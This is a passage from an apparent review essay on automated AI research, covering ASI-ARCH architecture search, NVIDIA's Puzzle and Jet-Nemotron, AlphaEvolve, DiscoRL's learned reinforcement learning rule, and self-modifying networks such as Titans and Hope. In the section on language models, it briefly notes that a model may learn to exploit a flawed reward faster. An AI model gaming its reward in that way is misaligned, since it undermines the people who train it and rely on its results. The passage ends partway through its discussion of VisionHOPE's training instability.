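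Xu and colleagues present ASI-ARCH as a move from automated optimization to automated innovation, but their own analysis supports a more modest claim. A language model that they used to trace the origin of each design component attributed 51.7% to the library of human papers, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Original ideas accounted for only 6.6% of the components in the 105 best designs. Those designs mostly combined familiar components, namely gates and convolutions, while the remaining designs used unusual ones more often. The agents also had to keep DeltaNet's interface and could not return to standard attention. Language models had replaced the fixed list with a much larger and more flexible space, but the search still stayed near human designs.

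The experiments include no random baseline, a weakness they share with early architecture search. About three quarters of the designs beat DeltaNet in the first stage, which could mean that the agents are good designers or that DeltaNet is easy to improve at 20 million weights. Xu and colleagues compare ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that also uses a language model to evolve code. With the same model and 120 attempts each, 37.4% of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced a valid result, against 8.3% for OpenEvolve, and ASI-ARCH's best design had a lower loss. This suggests that ASI-ARCH is well engineered, but a comparison with random recombinations of the same components would have been more informative.

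The paper also emphasizes that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. We would expect this from any search that beats a fixed baseline at a constant rate. Only steady improvement in the best design would show that more compute keeps producing progress.

Other results are more encouraging. The team wrote rules based on lessons from the best designs and applied them to three other types of model, each with 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA had started well behind the other two, and its gain mostly brought it level with them. Two shorter reruns of the search with a different language model reached similar best scores, and an AI-compiled library worked about as well as the human-curated one. The code is public, so others can check the findings, which was impossible for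 much of the earlier work.

### Searches that reached production

The searches with the clearest practical benefits have had narrower goals. In two examples from the chipmaker NVIDIA, researchers search for a better architecture after a model's main training. *Puzzle* (2024) starts with a trained language model of 70 billion weights. For each layer, it builds alternatives that need less computation, such as one with a simpler form of attention, and trains each to imitate the original layer. A solver then picks the combination that preserves the most quality within given speed and memory limits. The resulting model, which NVIDIA released, has 51 billion weights and fits on a single H100 GPU. It processes text 2.17 times as fast as the original and keeps 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. The retraining used about 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original model.

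*Jet-Nemotron* (2025) applies a similar approach to attention. It freezes the trained feed-forward layers, finds the few layers that most need full attention, and gives the others linear attention. Its 2-billion-parameter model is about as accurate as other open models of similar size and generates text up to 53.6 times as fast. The largest speedups come on very long inputs, where full attention is slowest.

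Searching after training avoids the most compute-intensive step of earlier methods, which was training each candidate from scratch. The outer loop can skip this step because candidates inherit most of their abilities from the existing model. This kind of search therefore depends on a large conventional training run and can't replace it. It mainly makes an existing model more efficient to run.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves the training run itself, but only by making it faster. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One search made a key matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Another produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data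 centers.

At this scale, a 1% saving easily makes up for the compute used to find it. On a run of 10 million chip-hours, it would free 100,000, five times what ASI-ARCH used in total. Google can also time the routine on the hardware that will run it and check that its output is correct, so there is little of the uncertainty about generalization that affects learned optimizers and new architectures. The loop is a case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors. But ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%, so improvements of this kind would have to become much larger or much more frequent to change the pace of AI progress.

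## DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule learned from experience

Unlike architecture search, which changes the network, DiscoRL changes only the learning rule, in this case for reinforcement learning. At each step of reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and may receive a reward. It has to learn a policy (a probability for each action) that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. They usually train it by bootstrapping, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes as using a learned value estimate to improve the estimate for the state before it. If a step earns a reward of 1 and the next state has an estimated value of 10, the current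 state's estimate should move towards 11, or a little less if later rewards count for less.

Standard reinforcement learning rules use ideas that people invented, such as value functions and bootstrapping. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2025, tries to find a better rule using an outer loop. The rule it found beat the best hand-designed rules on a major benchmark, though its successes so far are almost all in video games.

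### Learned Policy Gradient

DiscoRL's predecessor was Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, developed without giving it a value function. An LPG agent outputs a policy and, for each state, a vector y of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The learned rule is an LSTM that processes 20 steps of experience backwards, so later rewards can affect the updates for earlier actions. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount on later rewards, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It outputs a number π̂, which determines how much to raise or lower the chance of the chosen action, and a target ŷ for the predictions:

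change in weights ∝ π̂ · ∇ log π(chosen action) − α_y · ∇ KL(y, ŷ)

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and α_y sets how strongly the agent learns its predictions. At first y has no effect on behavior. It becomes useful only if the outer loop finds both something worth predicting and a way to use the predictions. This dependence made meta-training very unstable until the researchers added several stabilizing terms.

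The meta-training environments were 15 toy problems, mostly small grid worlds with objects to collect. The rest were chains of choices in which the first action determines a reward at the end. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of the 15. A variant that used an ordinary value function instead of LPG's own predictions did much worse than LPG. When the researchers examined y, they could recover the true values from it almost as accurately as from conventional estimates, so the outer loop had produced something close to a value function without being given one.

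The researchers then used LPG to train agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in its meta-training. The LSTM doesn't receive the observation or the list of available actions, so it can train agents in very different environments. LPG agents outperformed humans on 14 games. They trailed A2C overall but beat it on a few games, such as Tutankham. The number of games on which LPG agents outperformed humans rose quickly as the team added toy environments to meta-training, and the chains with delayed rewards helped considerably.

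### How DiscoRL works

Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on LPG, also led DiscoRL. The learned rule is again a neural network, called the meta-network, and the outer loop improves it in a repeating cycle, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe on the project's website:

1. Each agent in a large population plays in its own environment. Its network outputs a policy, a conventional value estimate for each action, and two sets of predictions with no preset meaning. One set, y, depends on the state, and the other, z, depends on the state and an action.
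2. The meta-network processes a short stretch of the agent's outputs, rewards and end-of-episode signals, again backwards. It outputs a target for the policy and for each set of predictions.
3. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
4. After a number of such updates, the system measures how well the agents now perform, computes how a change in the meta-network would have improved the result, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

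The agent's loss in the third step is

loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D measures the distance between a target and the agent's output. L_aux trains the value estimates and one other output, using targets that people defined. The outer loop in the fourth step uses the gradient

∇_η J ≈ average over agents of (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)

where η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for the agent's weights and J for the reward the agent earns. The first factor is the effect of the rule on the agent, and the second is the effect of the agent's weights on its reward.

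Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and only going left earns a reward of 1. The meta-network sets a target of 70% for left. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on the policy's two scores raises the chance of going left, and so the expected reward, from 0.5 to 0.599. A target of 71% would have raised it to 0.603. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the target is about 0.48, and backpropagation uses this slope to compute the gradient for the meta-network's weights. The predictions y and z affect behavior only indirectly, when the meta-network uses them to compute later policy targets, so their effect on the reward appears only after several updates.

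The outer loop therefore has to backpropagate through a window of agent updates, which uses a lot of memory and gives a truncated signal, as in learned optimizers. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to order these calculations that cuts memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25%. The DiscoRL team used this method, and also stored only a few intermediate results as checkpoints and recomputed the rest.

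### Seen and unseen games

The team ran discovery twice. The first run used the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and produced Disco57. The second, which produced Disco103, also used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. The table draws on the project's website and *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article. "Seen" means the benchmark was used in discovery.

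| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | Seen; beat all earlier published rules | Seen; about the same |
| ProcGen | Unseen; beat published methods | Seen; higher |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Seen; higher |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Unseen; third on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | Unseen; higher |
| Sokoban, box-pushing puzzles | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero, the best method |

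Disco57's main result is an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, which is the average score after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. On that scale, a typical agent scored almost 14 times as far above random play as the human did.

This score comes from the same games that the outer loop used to find the rule. Disco57 could not have memorized how to play them, because every test agent started from scratch and the meta-network never received the screen image, but it could still have become specialized to the way rewards arrive in those 57 games. That effect can be large, since LPG beat A2C on the toy problems used to discover it but lost to A2C on Atari. Disco57's win on ProcGen is therefore better evidence of a generally good rule than its higher-profile Atari result. NetHack is also a strong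 test because it looks nothing like an Atari game, and the agents had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards.

The main comparison on Atari was with MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. According to the summary, the *Nature* article reports that Disco57 scored higher and used wall-clock time more efficiently. On Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, MuZero did slightly better than Disco103.

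The rule also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training data than the agents used to discover it. VeLO, by contrast, fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models much larger than those in its meta-training. One possible reason for the difference is that DiscoRL leaves the weight updates to an ordinary optimizer. Its meta-network works with probabilities, predictions and rewards, which look much the same in large and small agents.

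### Compute for discovery

Discovering Disco57 took 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours, with 128 agents training at once. Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours, with 206 agents, or two for each environment. A TPUv3 chip has two cores, so the larger run used about 61,000 chip-hours. VeLO's meta-training used nearly 50 times as many, although on different chips. The figures for both DiscoRL runs presumably leave out the earlier experiments that led to the final design.

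The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as much experience as three full training runs on each game. This makes discovery much easier to amortize than VeLO's training was. If the rule let later agents reach a given score in 100 million steps instead of 200 million, six runs per game would save as much experience as discovery used. Breaking even on compute would probably take more runs, because backpropagating through an agent's learning takes more compute than the learning itself. But DeepMind has released Disco103's weights, so other users don't have to repeat the discovery.

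### More environments, better rules

Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rule improved as they increased the number, variety and complexity of the environments and the total experience. If the trend continues, progress in reinforcement learning could depend less on new ideas from researchers and more on compute and a supply of good environments. Two-level training in general also needs such a supply to be worthwhile.

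The comparison of Disco57 and Disco103 supports the trend but doesn't isolate variety as the cause, because Disco103 also used almost twice as many core-hours. Disco103 had an obvious advantage on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which were used to discover it. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are the fairest tests because neither rule was discovered on them, and Disco103 did better on all three. It did no better on Atari, so the extra environments made the rule more general without improving it where it already performed well. LPG also improved with more toy environments, at a much smaller scale.

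### What the predictions encode

LPG had mostly reinvented value functions, but DiscoRL's designers gave its agents conventional value estimates from the start, which left the predictions y and z free to encode something else. The *Nature* article reports that these predictions often spike shortly before important events, such as a large reward. They also carry information about the policy's future entropy, meaning how evenly the agent will spread its probability over the available actions. They depend on different parts of the screen from those that matter most for the policy or value estimates.

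The meta-network uses these predictions for a form of bootstrapping. When the researchers altered the predictions for later states, the targets for earlier states changed substantially. They had not programmed the bootstrapping, but using an LSTM that runs backwards through time made it easy to learn.

These findings suggest that the outer loop found signals that hand-designed rules neglect. They don't explain why the rule works, and researchers can't yet write it as a formula and improve it by hand, as they did with Lion. People also chose the agent's outputs, the form of its loss and the whole outer procedure. The search could not have found a rule that needed some other kind of output, just as early architecture search could not have found attention.

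### Independent tests in 2026

Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have repeated the discovery at full scale. The closest attempt, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), ran the same procedure for 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, and used about 616 GPU-hours. Unusually, each of its 16 training games was a set of neural networks with random weights, which determined how the state changed and which actions earned rewards. In principle, an unlimited number of such games could be generated.

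The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested. On four random games held back from discovery, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015. It scored below DQN on each of six games made by people. Gaspard also tested the released Disco103 on those six games. The table shows each method's average score across five agents, where higher is better.

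| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

A state-of-the-art rule did worse than a decade-old method on four of six games, and on Breakout it was barely better than an untrained rule. Its lead on Seaquest was also small compared with the variation between agents. But the conditions were very different from those in the *Nature* article. Gaspard's agents were tiny networks that received the console's memory instead of screen images and trained for only 4 million steps.

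The learning rate of 0.01 may not have suited every game either. Luo (2026) found in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that lowering it to 0.0003 on a simple catching game raised Disco103's final score from 0.974 to 0.995, though the agent took almost four times as long to master the game. The results are good evidence that Disco103 is not a reliable replacement for DQN in small, short experiments, but much weaker evidence about the large, long runs for which DeepMind developed it.

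Luo's study also examined a part of Disco103 that keeps a running memory across an agent's whole training. On the catching game, Disco103 kept working when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo held the memory at zero, Disco103 failed at the smaller scales. So the rule had learned to adjust to the size of the rewards, whereas hand-designed methods often need a separate mechanism for this.

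In another of Luo's experiments, the game's controls were suddenly reversed. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when both methods could store the same amount of past experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better in an earlier comparison, where the two stores differed in size. Other small tasks gave mixed results. Disco103 beat DQN at a version of the catching game that never resets, lost to it at a tracking task, and did no better at finding rare rewards.

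*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks, in which each agent's partner is also learning. The rule's discovery had not included any such tasks. With unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a kitchen game, Disco103 scored 10.0 and the hand-designed method MAPPO scored 3.0, though MAPPO scored 18.5 with its usual partner. In a navigation task, Disco103 trailed MAPPO after 131,000 steps but led after about a million. If that pattern is common, short tests will underestimate its performance.

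### Other ways to learn a rule

DiscoRL's outer loop follows gradients, but there are other ways to learn a rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on smaller learned components, including LPG and a learned optimizer called OPEN. They trained neural networks as rules, trained second networks to imitate the first, converted the networks into formulas, and asked a language model to propose rules as code.

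The language model needed to test only a few dozen candidates, and its rules often transferred best to new environments. But they were close variants of the hand-designed rules it started from and relied on learning rates that the researchers had tuned for each environment. When the rule had many inputs, as with OPEN, the simpler version of the search failed badly. For LPG, the researchers couldn't run the language-model search because they had no suitable hand-designed rule to start it from. They concluded that training a neural network was the most scalable approach, which supports DeepMind's choice.

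That conclusion is less secure now. The language model was o3-mini, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it failed partly because it had trouble writing working code with unfamiliar inputs. Goldie and colleagues also trained each learned rule only once, so luck may have affected the ranking. They cite other work in which evolution often found better rules than gradients did, which suggests that DiscoRL's outer loop may have room for improvement.

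### Language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models, so a much better rule for it could matter well beyond games. No published work appears to have used DiscoRL to train language models, and there are practical obstacles. DiscoRL's z needs a separate set of predictions for every action, and while an Atari agent has at most 18 actions, a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Games also give frequent and exact scores, whereas a language model may receive a single judgment on a long answer, and that judgment can be wrong. A better learning rule does not correct a bad reward, and the model may just learn to exploit it faster.

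*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies two-level training to the reward rather than to the learning rule, which stays hand-designed. The inner loop trains a language model on people's preferences, and the outer loop adjusts an extra reward signal across many tasks.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) introduces a more direct competitor, POISE, which uses language-model agents to rewrite GRPO, a common hand-designed rule for training language models. After testing 64 candidates, it found changes that substantially improved mathematical reasoning. The search starts from a rule that already works at scale and produces readable code, so a developer could adopt its results one change at a time. DiscoRL would first need a new design for its predictions and a new round of discovery on language tasks.

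## Hope and other networks that change their own weights

The learned rules in DiscoRL, VeLO and Celo2 stop changing once discovery or training ends. A self-modifying network keeps changing some of its own weights while it runs, so the way it learns can change too. In principle, such a network could improve the way it improves itself. Hope, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, is the most thoroughly tested recent example. It predicts text better than comparable models, but it modifies only a small memory that resets with each new text.

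### A network that can address its own weights

The idea is more than thirty years old. In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a recurrent network that could read and change any of its own weights. Every weight has a binary address. In a network with 1,024 weights, an address takes ten bits, so ten output units name the weight to read and another ten name the weight to change. A further output unit sets the size of the change:

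new w = w + Δ · g(distance between w's address and the address named)

Here g is close to 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise. The network also receives its own errors as inputs. Since the weights that choose addresses have addresses too, the network can change the way it changes itself, and so on without a theoretical limit.

An outer loop still has to make these abilities useful. Gradient descent sets the network's weights at the start of a sequence, and the network makes every change during the sequence itself. The outer loop trains the starting weights so that these later changes reduce the total error.

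Schmidhuber called his self-modifying network a thought experiment and ran no tests. He wanted to show that such a network is possible. The learning algorithm needs on the order of n² log n operations per time step for n weights, which is over a billion for a network with only 10,000 weights. It also has to search an error surface with many local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck.

### The delta rule

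Modern versions don't pick out one weight at a time. They treat a whole weight matrix W as a memory that stores values under keys, where keys and values are both vectors. Multiplying W by a key k retrieves whatever the matrix has stored under k. To store a value v, most of these networks use some form of the delta rule:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the value to store and the value the memory currently returns. The learning rate β sets how much of that error one update corrects.

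With β = 0.5, a key of length 1 and an empty matrix, the memory initially returns zero, so the error is the whole value v. After one presentation, the key retrieves 0.5v. A second presentation corrects half of the remaining error, raising recall to 0.75v. If the correct value then changes to zero, the next update lowers recall to 0.375v, so the rule gradually overwrites old values. Simple linear attention only adds, so after two presentations it would return 2v.

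The rule is also one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, ½‖Wk − v‖². Storing something in the memory is therefore one training step, and a network that does this for every token runs an inner training loop as it processes its input.

Overlapping keys interfere with each other. Suppose the memory returns exactly 8 for one key, and a second key of length 1 overlaps with it by 0.6. The second key already retrieves 4.8, although nobody has stored anything under it. One update that moves the 4.8 towards zero also cuts the first key's recall from 8 to 6.56. A matrix can hold only as many fully separate keys as each key has entries, and a long text contains far more tokens than that.

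### A matrix that rewrites itself

DeltaNet, the model from which ASI-ARCH's search started, applies the delta rule with two sets of weights. A slow matrix computes the key, value and learning rate for each token and never changes after training. A fast matrix stores the results. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the two. Their single matrix processes each input in three steps:

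1. It multiplies the input to produce an output, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β.
2. It looks up both k and q in itself, which gives Wk and Wq.
3. It moves the value stored under k towards the value it found under q: W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ.

The next input meets the changed matrix, including the parts that generate keys, queries and learning rates. (The real version also normalizes its inputs and uses four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix.)

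Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, and everything afterwards depends on it. The third step amounts to multiplying the old matrix by an adjustment, so a matrix that started at zero would stay at zero.

On miniImageNet, the few-photo test used for MAML, the self-modifying matrix scored 47.0% with one example per class and 61.4% with five. DeltaNet, which has fixed weights that update a changeable memory, scored 47.0% and 62.7%. Both were slightly below MAML's published results. In this test of a single kind of task, self-modification brought no benefit over DeltaNet.

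Self-modification helped somewhat when the task changed without warning. Irie and colleagues showed the models a stream of handwritten characters that switched to miniImageNet photos partway through. On the photos, the self-modifying matrix averaged 53.3% accuracy and DeltaNet 50.4%. They also trained one agent on six ProcGen games at once and tested it on new levels. The self-modifying agent scored 20.0, DeltaNet 18.6, and the same design with self-modification removed 15.3. DeltaNet's update rule is fixed, yet it made most of the gain over the version without self-modification, and the remaining 1.4 points are within the spread between runs.

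The agent needed long stretches without resets to benefit from changing its own weights. When the researchers reset its weight changes every 50 steps, its test score fell to 16.1. It was also slower, at about 1,700 game steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for a conventional recurrent network.

Irie and colleagues present their work as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but they did not measure whether the matrix got better at improving itself. They also warn that the matrix's changes to itself are not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained on.

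### Layers that train as they read

Language models are a natural use for such memories. Standard attention needs more computation for each new token as a text gets longer. A memory of fixed size avoids this growth, but it is useful only if it can compress the text well.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, made the memory a small model in its own right, and trained it on the text as the larger network read it. For each token x, the layer takes a gradient step on

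loss = ‖f(θ_K x) − θ_V x‖²

where f is the small model, and θ_K and θ_V are matrices that turn the token into a key and a value. If f is a single matrix and the layer updates after every token, this is the delta rule. But f can also be a network with several layers, which can store more complicated relationships.

This is two-level training inside one language model. The inner loop trains f on the current text. The outer loop is ordinary pretraining, which adjusts θ_K, θ_V and the rest of the network to predict the next token. It backpropagates through the inner steps, so pretraining determines what the inner loop trains f to do. As with in-context learning in ordinary transformers, this needs no separate meta-training run.

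The main difficulty is speed, because each inner step depends on the one before and GPUs are fastest when they do many calculations at once. Sun and colleagues process tokens in groups of 16 and compute the whole group's gradients from the same starting weights. Larger groups are faster up to a point, but the layer learns less from them. If the whole text forms one group and f is a matrix that starts at zero, the layer becomes linear attention. In a model with 125 million weights, replacing one group of 2,048 tokens with groups of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change.

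Sun and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights. With 2,000 tokens of context, the version with a matrix memory performed about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a modern recurrent network, for the same training compute. With 8,000 tokens, it did better than Mamba. In texts of 32,000 tokens, Mamba stopped benefiting from extra context after about 16,000, while the new layers kept improving. The version with a two-layer memory looked most promising on long texts but ran slowly, and they say it is not yet clear whether such memories can justify the extra time. Tandon and colleagues' later method, which trains some of the model's main weights on the text, is a similar approach.

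### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting to this kind of memory:

S ← μ · S − β · ∇loss

M ← r · M + S

M is the memory, a small neural network, and the loss again compares what M returns for a key with the correct value. The gradient is larger for tokens that are surprising given what the memory holds, so those tokens change it most. S carries some of that surprise forward, because the tokens just after an unexpected event often matter too, even when they are easy to predict. The model keeps a share r of the old memory. It computes μ, β and r afresh for each token, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes.

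Titans updates the contents of its memory as it reads, but the matrices that turn each token into a key and a value to store stay fixed after pretraining. Most versions pair the memory with attention over recent tokens.

The paper reports that its models, with 170 million to 760 million weights, beat modern recurrent networks and transformers with the same attention window. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025), an outside test, found more mixed results. The researchers had to rebuild the model because Google had released no code and the description was ambiguous in places. They tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and recommending products. Titans did not always beat established methods, which they attribute to the way it splits its input into chunks, but its memory consistently improved on attention alone. Their version was small, so its results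 are better evidence about whether the memory works than about how Titans would compare at scale.

### How Hope works

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe Hope as a combination of two parts. The first is a self-modifying version of Titans. It replaces most of the fixed matrices with memories, so that the model has five of them: one for content, and one each to produce the keys, the values, the learning rate β and the share r to keep. For each token x:

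k = M_key(x), v = M_value(x), β = M_rate(x), r = M_keep(x)

Each memory M then computes its own target, M(v), and updates itself:

M ← M(r · I − β k kᵀ) − β · ∇‖M(k) − M(v)‖²

(I is the identity matrix, and the formula treats each memory as a matrix, although Hope's memories are small two-layer networks.) The memory that sets the learning rate thus changes at the rate it has just set. Like Irie and colleagues' matrix, the system generates the values it stores. One matrix, which produces the query that reads from the content memory, never changes after pretraining.

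To keep training fast, Hope also processes its input in chunks. It computes all the keys, values and rates for a chunk from its memories as they were at the start of that chunk, so a change in how the model learns takes effect only when the next chunk begins.

The second part is a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different frequencies. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward layers hold much of what the model learned in pretraining and don't change when the model is used. In Hope, one block might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. Blocks that update more often adapt faster but forget sooner, so a slower block may still hold information that an update has erased from a faster one.

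Hope is far more limited than the phrase "self-modifying" might suggest. Pretraining sets the starting state of every memory, the form of the update, the loss that drives it and the number of memories. While reading, the model can change its learning rate or how it forms keys, but it can't replace gradient descent, add a new kind of memory or change what counts as an error. The self-modifying memories are also small, as Behrouz and colleagues note, and what they learn is lost when the context ends. Only more pretraining, run by people, can improve the memories Hope starts with when it reads a new text.

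### Language modeling

Behrouz and colleagues trained models from scratch, those with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and those with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on eight tests of language and common sense.

| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B |
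|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| DeltaNet | 24.52 | 49.6% | 18.62 | 51.4% |
| Test-time training layers | 24.17 | 49.4% | 18.42 | 55.6% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

(For test-time training layers at 760 million weights, the paper prints an average of 47.3%, but the eight scores it lists average 49.4%.)

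Hope's lead did not shrink at the larger size, whereas the leads of Celo2 and ASI-ARCH's designs did. Its perplexity was about 7% lower than Titans' at the smaller size and about 8% lower at the larger one. Its accuracy lead over the transformer grew from 2.2 points to 4.7. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models were also trained on over three times as much text.

Like ASI-ARCH's tests, the comparison matches models by size and training tokens rather than compute. This favors Hope if updating its memories slows training. The baselines may also be weak. DeltaNet's perplexity after 100 billion tokens is 18.62, worse than the 17.00 that ASI-ARCH's developers reported for a DeltaNet of the same size after 15 billion. Different training text or tokenization could explain the gap, but it is a good reason for outside researchers to rerun the comparison.

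The researchers tested which parts matter by removing or replacing them one at a time. The full model's average perplexity over two text collections was 12.24. It rose to 13.77 when an ordinary fixed matrix replaced the key memory, 13.90 when one replaced the value memory, and 13.04 without the multi-frequency blocks. Making the query fixed had almost no effect, at 12.19.

So self-modification seems to contribute to the result, but these differences probably overstate how much. Titans, which fixes both keys and values, averages about 13.5 on the same two collections, better than Hope with only one of them fixed. The parts of Hope appear to depend on each other, so removing any one leaves the rest badly matched. A fairer test would retune each reduced version.

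### Retrieval from long texts

Hope does much worse when it has to find exact details in a long text. To test this, the researchers hide one or more facts in a large amount of other text and then ask for them. The table shows accuracy at 16,000 tokens. Titans and Hope use no attention here. Hope-Attention replaces Hope's self-modifying memories with full attention and keeps the multi-frequency blocks.

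| Task | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| One long identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| One fact among many similar ones (multi-key) | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |
| Several questions at once | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 30.6 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 24.8 |

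Hope beats Titans on every task where Titans falls short of a perfect score. On multi-key retrieval, however, Hope scores 14.8 and the transformer scores 61.4. Even at 4,000 tokens, Hope scores 29.4 against the transformer's 79.4. Multi-key retrieval is hard for a compressed memory because many stored facts have similar keys, which interfere with each other. Attention avoids this problem by keeping every key separately, but this makes reading slower.

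Hope-Attention roughly matches the transformer but lacks Hope's self-modifying part, so the tests don't show that one model can have both self-modification and a transformer's recall. Titans offers a likely way to get both, since it already combines a memory with attention over recent tokens, though that attention would not reach far back in a long text.

Hope also clearly beats attention on some tasks. Transformers struggle to track a state that changes with each new symbol, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A transformer scored below 50% on that problem, while Hope scored 100%, as it did on five other tests with artificial languages. An LSTM also got perfect scores, as did the matrix from Irie and colleagues, but neither can process a text in parallel during training, so both are slow to train at scale.

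On BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through very long documents, Hope kept performing well with up to 10 million tokens, while Titans declined quickly after 1 million. The researchers had fine-tuned these small models for the task, and they say performance can drop significantly without that.

### Learning new tasks in sequence

Much of the interest in Hope comes from the prospect of models that keep learning after release. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. Behrouz and colleagues tested for it by having models learn to sort text into a growing set of categories. The three datasets cover 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question to a bank, and 70 topics from Wikipedia. On all three, Hope did better than a standard method that protects important weights, a system with an external learner, and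 in-context learning.

These results come from existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, not from the self-modifying memories. The researchers kept the attention layers, set the feed-forward blocks to update at different frequencies, and trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. The in-context baseline received the same extra training. The results are good evidence for multi-frequency updates, which developers could add to models they already have, but they don't show whether a network benefits from changing its own learning rule.

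The same is true of a test in which the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the prompt. With ordinary in-context learning, performance collapsed when the models learned the second language after the first. A version with three extra levels of memory almost recovered the scores that in-context learning had achieved on each language alone. Behrouz and colleagues still say that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity must lose some information to make room for more.

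*Nested Learning* also applies the idea of several timescales to optimizers. Its optimizer, M3, adds a slowly updated average of gradients to Muon. M3 reached a lower loss than Muon or AdamW when training image models with 24 million and 86 million weights, but each step takes longer than Muon's, and the paper expects difficulties with larger networks. M3 is designed by hand, so it is another competitor to learned optimizers.

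### VisionHOPE and the problem of stability

No outside group appears to have reproduced Hope's language results. The closest work is *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which built an image-recognition network around Hope's five self-modifying memories and found that the original update made training unstable.

The reason is a feedback loop. When the memories are matrices, as they are in VisionHOPE, the update multiplies every memory by the same factor:

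M ← M(r · I − β k kᵀ − β(k − v)kᵀ)

In a one-dimensional example with k = 1, v = 3, r = 0.95 and β = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.45. Ten such steps would make the memory 41 times as large. In the real system, the memories also produce the next values and rates, so their growth can cause further growth.

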